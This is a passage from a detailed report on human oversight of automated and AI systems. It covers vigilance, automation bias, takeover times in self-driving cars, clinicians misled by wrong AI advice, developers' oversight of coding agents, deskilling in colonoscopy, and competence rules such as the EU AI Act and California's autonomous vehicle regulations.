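| Mode confusion | A person is wrong about which mode the system is in | A driver goes on reading after the car has switched from level 3 to level 2 |

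Shorter shifts might help a tired safety driver but would not help one who believes the car is still responsible for watching the road.

#### Vigilance decline

Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key when it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

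Most recent experiments on people and AI are too short to show such a decline. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session with a median of 30 trials. Such short sessions provide little evidence about how well people supervise a system at the end of a 12-hour shift.

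#### Complacency

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants perform a simulated flying task while automation monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, so the problem came from how participants divided their attention, not simply from laziness. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention.

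For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks by themselves. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They may not have been complacent, because they generally gave the agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards.

#### Loss of situation awareness

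In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested what happens when people hand decisions to an automated system that then fails. Participants who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions by themselves afterwards. They noticed the basic facts about as well as other participants but understood less of what those facts meant. This matters for any test of a fallback user, because a driver may be able to report a lorry ahead without having grasped that it is braking.

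*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that few mentioned the problem and none measured it systematically over time. One set of interviews in intensive care suggested that more automation could make clinicians slower to detect errors.

#### Mode confusion

Sarter and Woods described how airline pilots lose track of which mode the automation is in, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). The standard example is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that read it as 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent.

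Software agents may create similar conditions. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another team had set up the agent and probably chosen its underlying model. A second developer had left the default mode on. These developers knew they lacked information, unlike a person with mode confusion, who is confident and wrong. The interviews do not show how often mode confusion happens with agents.

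### How quickly drivers take over

A fallback user has to rebuild situation awareness within seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent.

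Average takeover time is of limited use in a safety case because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself. Ten seconds is plenty for the average driver in these studies but not for the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's, so the car must still be able to stop safely without the driver.

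Drivers also need time after taking the wheel before they drive well. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A test that stops timing when the driver touches the wheel would miss most of this period.

Practice during the experiment probably also makes takeover times shorter in simulators than on the road. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, whereas a driver on the road may have gone six months without one.

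### Automation bias in medical imaging

In an early experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time. They responded to 59% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students with only the gauges responded to 97%. This second result is closer to complacency, since the students with the aid had stopped checking for themselves.

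Radiologists can make the same kind of mistake. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
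|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. However, the table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones. These readers might have rated fewer than 80% of images correctly with no suggestion, so some of the gap may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one.

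Two pathology studies report much lower figures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers 560 assessments in which experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of them, the expert's estimate then crossed a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. In a randomised trial of a lung pathology tool, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. In 12 of those, readers had adopted an erroneous AI output.

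Much of the difference comes from how often the AI was wrong. In the mammography experiment, it was wrong in 30% of the later cases. In the lung trial, it was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. If the 12 harmful adoptions all fall among those 120, readers followed about one wrong output in ten. A hospital therefore needs to know both the tool's error rate and how likely its staff are to follow an error, because a very accurate tool can cause little harm overall even when staff are poor at catching its errors.

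### Physicians given wrong advice by language models

A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, unlike a system that only suggests a mammogram rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial held in Pakistan in 2025, tested how 44 physicians handled this. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

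Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set containing errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The average covers all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. But as with the mammograms, the comparison group received correct advice. The trial therefore shows that even physicians with training do much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not whether they would have done better without AI.

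In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased lists helped much less, and having the model reason further did not restore the benefit.

Citing sources can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers dermatology questions and cites supporting documents. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the system's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

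The effect depended heavily on the citations. When the system was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so other features of the questions may have contributed. Citations are meant to help users check the system's answers, but they don't serve that purpose when they seem to support a wrong one.

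### When people and AI do better together

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did better with AI than without it. A stricter test is whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied this test to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they reported the results as Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better than the baseline.

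| Combination compared with | Experiments included | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | All | −0.23 |
| The better of the two | Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two | Creating content | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| The better of the two | Person alone better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two | AI alone better than person alone | −0.54 |

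The last two rows are the most important for oversight. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues help explain them. In one, people who were 81% accurate at recognising birds worked with an AI that was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. In another, people who were only 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews worked with an AI that was also 73% accurate, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

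This is awkward for anyone who adds human review to a highly accurate system, because combinations did worst when the AI outperformed the person checking it, and that will happen more often as the AI improves. More recent evidence is consistent with this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In the earlier face-matching studies reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with AI assistance were never more accurate than the AI alone.

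These results do not show that removing the person would make a system safer, because most of the experiments measured average accuracy and gave every mistake equal weight. A physician who overturns several harmless suggestions but catches one lethal dose may lower average accuracy and still save a life. In the terms Gaube and colleagues use, the physician and the system would have failed at synergy but succeeded at error detection. A deployer who makes this argument needs evidence that staff catch the dangerous errors in particular, which average accuracy does not provide.

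#### The role of feedback

Berger and colleagues think this picture is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Their reanalysis of the same studies found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, the person and system together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), while without it they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.17), but neither effect was clearly different from zero.

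The contrast was sharper in experiments that also offered explanations of the AI's output, where the estimate was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This makes sense, because an explanation is more useful to someone who has learned which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. However, none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their result is only a correlation.

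Feedback is also harder to provide at work. A physician who rejects a suggested dose never learns how the patient would have responded to it, and a remote assistant may never learn what a car did after receiving an answer. Waymo could in principle use its logs to give remote assistants that information.

### How developers oversee software agents

Programmers are in some ways ideal overseers, since they understand software and can test it before anyone uses it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. They identified four kinds of oversight:

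- **Before a task:** developers set limits, such as a list of files the agent must never delete.
- **During planning:** they agree a plan with the agent and divide the work into small pieces.
- **While the agent works:** they watch its actions and interrupt when necessary.
- **Afterwards:** they review and test the code.

Developers rarely watched agents at work. When they did interrupt, correcting the agent was often unreliable, and one developer said they had to stop, rewrite the instructions and start again. Developers most often supervised agents by reviewing finished code, but they found code they had not written hard to understand. They also had to do another full review after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

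To cope with the volume, they used four shortcuts. The second column gives ways in which each could fail.

| Shortcut | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Read the agent's plan and assume that it followed the plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests do not cover the fault |
| Skim the code, or the agent's summary of it | The fault is subtle, or the summary leaves it out |
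| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | The developer cannot recognise a mistake |

The last shortcut is the most worrying because developers rely on the agent most where they are least able to check its work. One developer released a feature written in the programming language Go after learning the language for about a month, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another became more confident when two agents gave similar answers, though both may make the same mistake.

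Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This is fair, since nobody can read unlimited code. But the researchers did not count the faults that the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were fairly experienced with agents, so less experienced users may well do worse. Not watching would also be harder to justify on longer tasks, because an agent could do a lot of misdirected work before anyone reviewed it.

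### What healthcare studies rarely measure

In Strong and colleagues' review, 121 of the 140 studies reported positive results, which ranged from better diagnoses to users simply liking a tool. The reviewers warn against reading this total as an estimate of clinical benefit. Several measurements that a safety case would need are uncommon.

| What researchers measured or studied | Number of studies |
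|---|---|
| Clinicians' trust in the AI, by any method | 57 of 140 |
| Trust, judged from what clinicians actually did | 17 of those 57 |
| Whether trust matched the AI's correctness | 6 of those 57 |
| Outcomes for patients, in studies of treatment decisions | 4 of 26 |
| How an organisation put a tool into use | 11 of 140 |

Most of the 57 studies of trust asked clinicians how they felt. Physicians may say they are sceptical of a recommender and still follow it on a night shift, so a survey cannot replace a record of which recommendations physicians accept and reject.

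Strong and colleagues found that 36 of 67 diagnostic studies comparing clinicians with and without AI also reported how the AI did alone. For the other 31, readers cannot tell whether clinicians using the AI did better or worse than the AI alone. Researchers often discussed patient safety and accountability but rarely tested them. Some studies described extra work that measures of speed can miss, such as handling false alarms and explaining the AI's behaviour to colleagues.

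### Do the remedies work?

Designers have proposed many methods to help people supervise automated systems better. In 35 papers, Hughes, Jia and Sujan (2026, *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*) found 330 principles for explanations alone. There is much less evidence about what these methods achieve.

#### Explanations

Explanations of an AI's advice help in some studies and do harm in others. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI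 reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect overall.

Developers therefore need to test an explanation on wrong outputs before claiming that it will enable physicians to catch errors. Explanations may still be useful for other purposes, such as investigating incidents.

#### Confidence displays

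Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall effect of displaying the AI's confidence. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, displaying it improved diagnoses on average, but clinicians did worse when the AI's confidence was very high.

A newer trial is more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained serious errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may have worked because it did not come from the model that made the mistake. It will probably help least when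 all the models make the same mistake. The researchers also inserted the errors deliberately, and those may be easier for other models to detect than mistakes a model makes by itself.

#### Attention monitoring

A car can use a camera or sensors in the steering wheel to check whether the driver is attentive. This catches a driver who is looking at a phone, but it can miss one who is watching the road without expecting to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues showed this on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Their 76 participants supervised a highly reliable car for about half an hour before it failed to avoid an object in its path. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

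Drivers also adapt to the systems that monitor their attention. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles using Tesla's Autopilot over about a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings and usually responded within seconds by nudging the wheel. Over time, fewer warnings escalated, partly because drivers had learned what would stop them. Bainbridge had noticed a similar problem when operators were made to write down readings to stay alert, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

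#### Independent judgement first

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's output appears to help somewhat against automation bias, as Sterz and colleagues noted, but the medical evidence is less clear. Everett and colleagues' trial tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion, and each improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. In another study, reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

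These results may not conflict. If the AI is usually right, seeing its answer early can raise average accuracy while making people worse at spotting the exceptions. A hospital that relies on physicians to catch rare errors should compare the two orders on cases where the AI is wrong. It also has to consider that physicians who make a full assessment before opening the recommender may see fewer patients.

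#### Workload limits

Several results suggest that lighter workloads would help people supervise automated systems. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored almost perfectly when they had no other task. Mackworth's participants maintained their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often the AI misled pathologists, but when they were misled under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

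Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which a time limit made clinicians' diagnoses worse, but AI assistance made them as good as those of colleagues without a limit. AI can therefore compensate for a staff shortage while its advice is good, which makes the shortage harder to notice until the advice is bad. None of these studies shows how many cases an hour are too many for a radiologist or a remote assistant, so each deployer has to work out the maximum from its own records.

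### From the laboratory to trained staff at work

Many of the participants in these experiments were qualified professionals, but few were studied while doing their jobs. Of the 45 clinical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and only two in real clinics. Twelve used a pretend AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Only one followed clinicians' use of AI over time.

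Professional experience gives some protection, as the mammogram results show, but a short course on AI may not give much. The physicians in Pakistan had completed one and still followed bad advice. Jackson and colleagues found studies in which clinicians who knew more about AI performed no better with it, or performed worse.

Experiments also differ from practice in how often the AI is wrong. Researchers often make it wrong in a third or half of cases so that they have enough errors to analyse, while a tool in service may be wrong in one case in fifty. Fewer errors mean fewer opportunities for harm, but Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment suggests that steady reliability also makes people less likely to notice a failure. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore overestimate how often people would notice the errors of a tool that is rarely wrong. On the other hand, clinicians at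 work can examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and most experiments allow none of these.

Trained staff may also ignore good advice. Jackson and colleagues cite real deployments in which clinicians rejected the AI's recommendations when these conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. Strong and colleagues found cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw the AI make a mistake, even though it was performing within the expected range. If a hospital warns its physicians only about automation bias, they could end up ignoring correct recommendations.

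## Training, competence and loss of skill

A hospital that wants its physicians to follow good advice and reject bad advice will probably start with a training course, which is quicker to arrange than a new screen and cheaper than extra staff. Preston and colleagues count competency and skill mix among the factors that help or hinder the use of technology, so a safety case will often rely on them. Its author then has to find stronger evidence of staff competence than an attendance list.

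### Training, competence and qualification

Training is an activity, such as attending a course, practising in a simulator or working beside an experienced colleague. Competence is the ability to do a particular task to a required standard in actual working conditions. A qualification is formal recognition, such as a licence or certificate, that a person met a stated requirement on a certain date.

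People can have training, certification or competence without having the other two. A nurse who has used an infusion pump for ten years may be competent with it without having taken the manufacturer's course. A physician may hold a certificate for a sepsis recommender but no longer be competent with it because its screen has changed completely.

A course completion record shows that someone attended and, if the course ended with a quiz, what they knew at the time. It doesn't show what they will remember in a year or whether they will apply it on a busy night shift. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a course on AI, yet did much worse when the advice contained errors. A safety case that cited their certificates as proof that they would catch such errors would have been wrong.

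### From task analysis to withdrawal from duty

Suppose a robotaxi company wants its remote assistants to answer questions about school buses reliably. The steps in this example are standard in safety-critical work.

The company first breaks the task into steps. The assistant reads the question, finds the vehicle in the image, decides whether it is a school bus, checks its lights and stop arm, recalls the local rule, and then answers or says the image is too poor to tell. For each step, the analyst asks what could go wrong and what the assistant needs to know or see.

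A training need is a gap between what a task demands and what the people doing it can already do. An experienced driver may read traffic well but not know that the rules differ between states. In Washington State, drivers need not stop for an oncoming school bus on a road with three or more lanes, whereas Texas generally exempts them only if the two directions have separate roadways. Needs also differ between jobs. Members of Waymo's event response team, for example, also have to arrange towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Training cannot close some gaps, such as when the bus's lights do not show up in the camera picture and the company needs a better camera.

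Simulator practice lets assistants see in a day rare situations that they might otherwise see once a year. The company can replay recorded scenes, put other cars in the queue, and include images for which "cannot tell" is the right answer. However, trainees who see a school bus in every tenth query will learn to expect one, so some sessions should present such situations only as often as they occur in real work.

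The assessment needs scenes the trainee has not seen before and an assessor who did not teach the course. Some mistakes, such as answering "No" when the stop arm is out, should fail the trainee whatever the total score. A short test can still be misleading, because a trainee who gets one answer in ten wrong has about a 12% chance of answering 20 in a row correctly.

Good results produced with a system's help can also hide a lack of competence. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. An employer who relies on engineers to find an assistant's mistakes should therefore test them without the assistant.

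The company can set the interval for refresher training by retesting some of its assistants after three, six and twelve months to see when performance drops. A new city, a change in the law or a software update that alters the questions should also trigger a refresher.

Finally, the company decides in advance when to take an assistant off duty, such as after a failed assessment, a long absence or a run of wrong answers in the logs, and how that person can return. It also has to keep checking for these problems. The self-driving company Pony.AI temporarily lost its California testing permit after it let people with traffic violations work as test drivers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

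### What training can and cannot do

Training can correct false beliefs about a system, such as the belief that a level 2 car will brake for anything in its path. It can also make rare tasks, such as taking over from the car, familiar, though nobody knows how long this benefit lasts on the road.

Knowing a system's limits does not ensure that people act on them, as the crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track study showed.

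Few trials have tested whether training reduces automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants in a simulated flying task about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. These participants were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but no better at noticing events the aid had failed to report. This is plausible, since nothing prompts people to use their training when the aid reports nothing. Training may therefore help a remote assistant question the wording of a query, but it is less likely to help a safety driver notice a pedestrian the car has failed to detect.

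Letting trainees see an aid fail may work better than warning them that it can. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people were trained to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not thoroughly enough. The experiment was too small to show how many wrong recommendations operators would catch in service after such training, but it suggests that a hospital should include wrong advice in its practice cases.

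The Pakistani trial does not settle the question because every physician in it had taken the course. Researchers would need to randomly assign clinicians to training or no training, then measure months later how often each group accepts wrong advice and rejects correct advice.

Training is a poor remedy for long, uneventful watches, where breaks like those in Mackworth's experiment are likely to help more. Training also cannot supply missing information, such as the age of the readings used to suggest a dose.

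### The Polish colonoscopy study

Competence can also fade when automation takes over people's daily work, as Bainbridge warned, but direct evidence from medicine is scarce. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study of this skill loss in clinicians.

That study is Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the large intestine with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with examinations done without AI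 in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
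| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They attribute it to regular users of an AI tool becoming less motivated and focused when they have to decide without it. An earlier experiment offers some support, since endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping.

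#### Objections to a causal reading

The examinations after AI arrived differed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the extra work may have left the endoscopists rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead.

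Chance may explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%) also had the largest drop (12.1 percentage points). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by results closer to the average.

The results for AI-assisted examinations also fit poorly with the deskilling explanation. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. If the tool helps, as many randomised trials have found, something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some of those trials exaggerated AI's benefit because their unassisted endoscopists had already become worse.

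It is also unclear how much harm the fall would cause. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. These are the more dangerous kind, but they were too rare for a reliable comparison.

#### A Norwegian follow-up

In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across, because this did not require laboratory results.

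| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they were using it. Afterwards, neither group differed clearly from its baseline. The inexperienced group's apparent lasting gain, to 36.3%, arose largely because endoscopists with low detection rates did few of the final examinations.

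This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced group, the confidence interval still allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once endoscopists stop using the tool. Even a temporary loss would matter in a hospital that uses AI every day and loses access to it during a network failure.

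Other studies conflict with the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but they followed only six endoscopists. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reasonably calls the evidence inconsistent. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their Polish study as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials.

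#### When a lost skill matters

Loss of skill may be clearer after longer exposure. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Some lost skills are not worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Chehade says that, fifteen or twenty years later, they no longer need to. His point is fair for skills that technology has made unnecessary, but patients in the intervening years still needed surgeons who could perform open surgery.

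Safety engineers can ask more narrowly whether the safety case relies on the skill. If a hospital plans to continue colonoscopies when the AI is down, it needs endoscopists who can find adenomas without it. If it would postpone them, it can accept more loss of that skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, similarly argue that endoscopists may simply move their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities they need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

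The audits may be the more valuable half of this advice. The Polish endoscopists already did almost half their examinations without AI, so if the tool caused the decline, that much unassisted work did not prevent it. The decline showed up when results from unassisted examinations were measured separately.

### How aviation preserves manual flying

Airlines have had to deal with loss of skill for decades because autopilots do most of the flying. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots, which suggests that practice helps maintain skill.

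Thinking skills may fade faster than physical ones. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A test of whether a pilot can hold a course would have missed these problems.

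Aviation regulators require recent practice as well as initial training. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and those made in a simulator can count. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots to fly manually in emergencies such as stalls and unreliable airspeed readings. The Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable.

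Hospitals could copy much of this by setting a minimum number of unassisted examinations and regularly testing staff on recorded cases. It is harder to do for private cars, because nobody checks whether the owner of a level 3 car has practised a takeover in the past year, whereas an airline can ground a pilot who fails a simulator check. Manufacturers should therefore assume that some fallback users have had no practice.

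### Competence requirements

#### AI literacy in the EU

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required developers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 requires them only to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, as Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains. Under the new text, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

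The European Union said it made the change mainly because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies in particular. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) describes the result as a compromise between the Council, which wanted a purely voluntary approach, and Parliament, which wanted a more prescriptive one.

The Article 4 duty covers organisations of any size, and contractors as well as employees. According to *AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, it does not require standard courses or certificates. The regulator warns that a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if it leads to harm. It recommends that organisations identify needs, keep records, evaluate their measures and offer refreshers. These steps resemble the start of a proper training programme, but a hospital could comply with Article 4 without ever testing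 whether a physician can spot a dangerous dose.

Article 26 is closer to a competence standard, because it requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers have to work out what "necessary" means for each task. Like the other high-risk rules, this duty does not apply yet.

#### Safety drivers and remote staff in California

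California requires companies to train safety drivers to operate the test vehicle. According to the California State Assembly paper, these drivers also need three years' driving experience, no more than one penalty point, no drink- or drug-driving offence in ten years, and no at-fault crash that caused death or serious injury. Most of these conditions concern ordinary driving, so they help to exclude reckless drivers but are little help in identifying who can watch a car drive itself for three hours. In Britain, the standards body BSI offers voluntary guidance on selecting, training and managing safety operators in *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (2021).

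Under rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must report each time a test driver takes over because the system has failed. These reports could help assess how well takeovers work, but they will omit failures that the driver never noticed. The rules also set licensing qualifications and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

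#### Ship control centres

The international convention on seafarers' training, STCW, applies to people serving on board ships, so it does not directly cover operators ashore, even when they do work that would require a certificate at sea. The IMO plans to introduce a mandatory version of its code for autonomous ships in 2032. Meanwhile, DNV has published a competence standard for operators in remote control centres and a scheme for certifying them. Sea experience is probably useful in these jobs, but it does not show that somebody can supervise several ships through screens, without feeling them move.

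### Does a remote assistant need a local driving licence?

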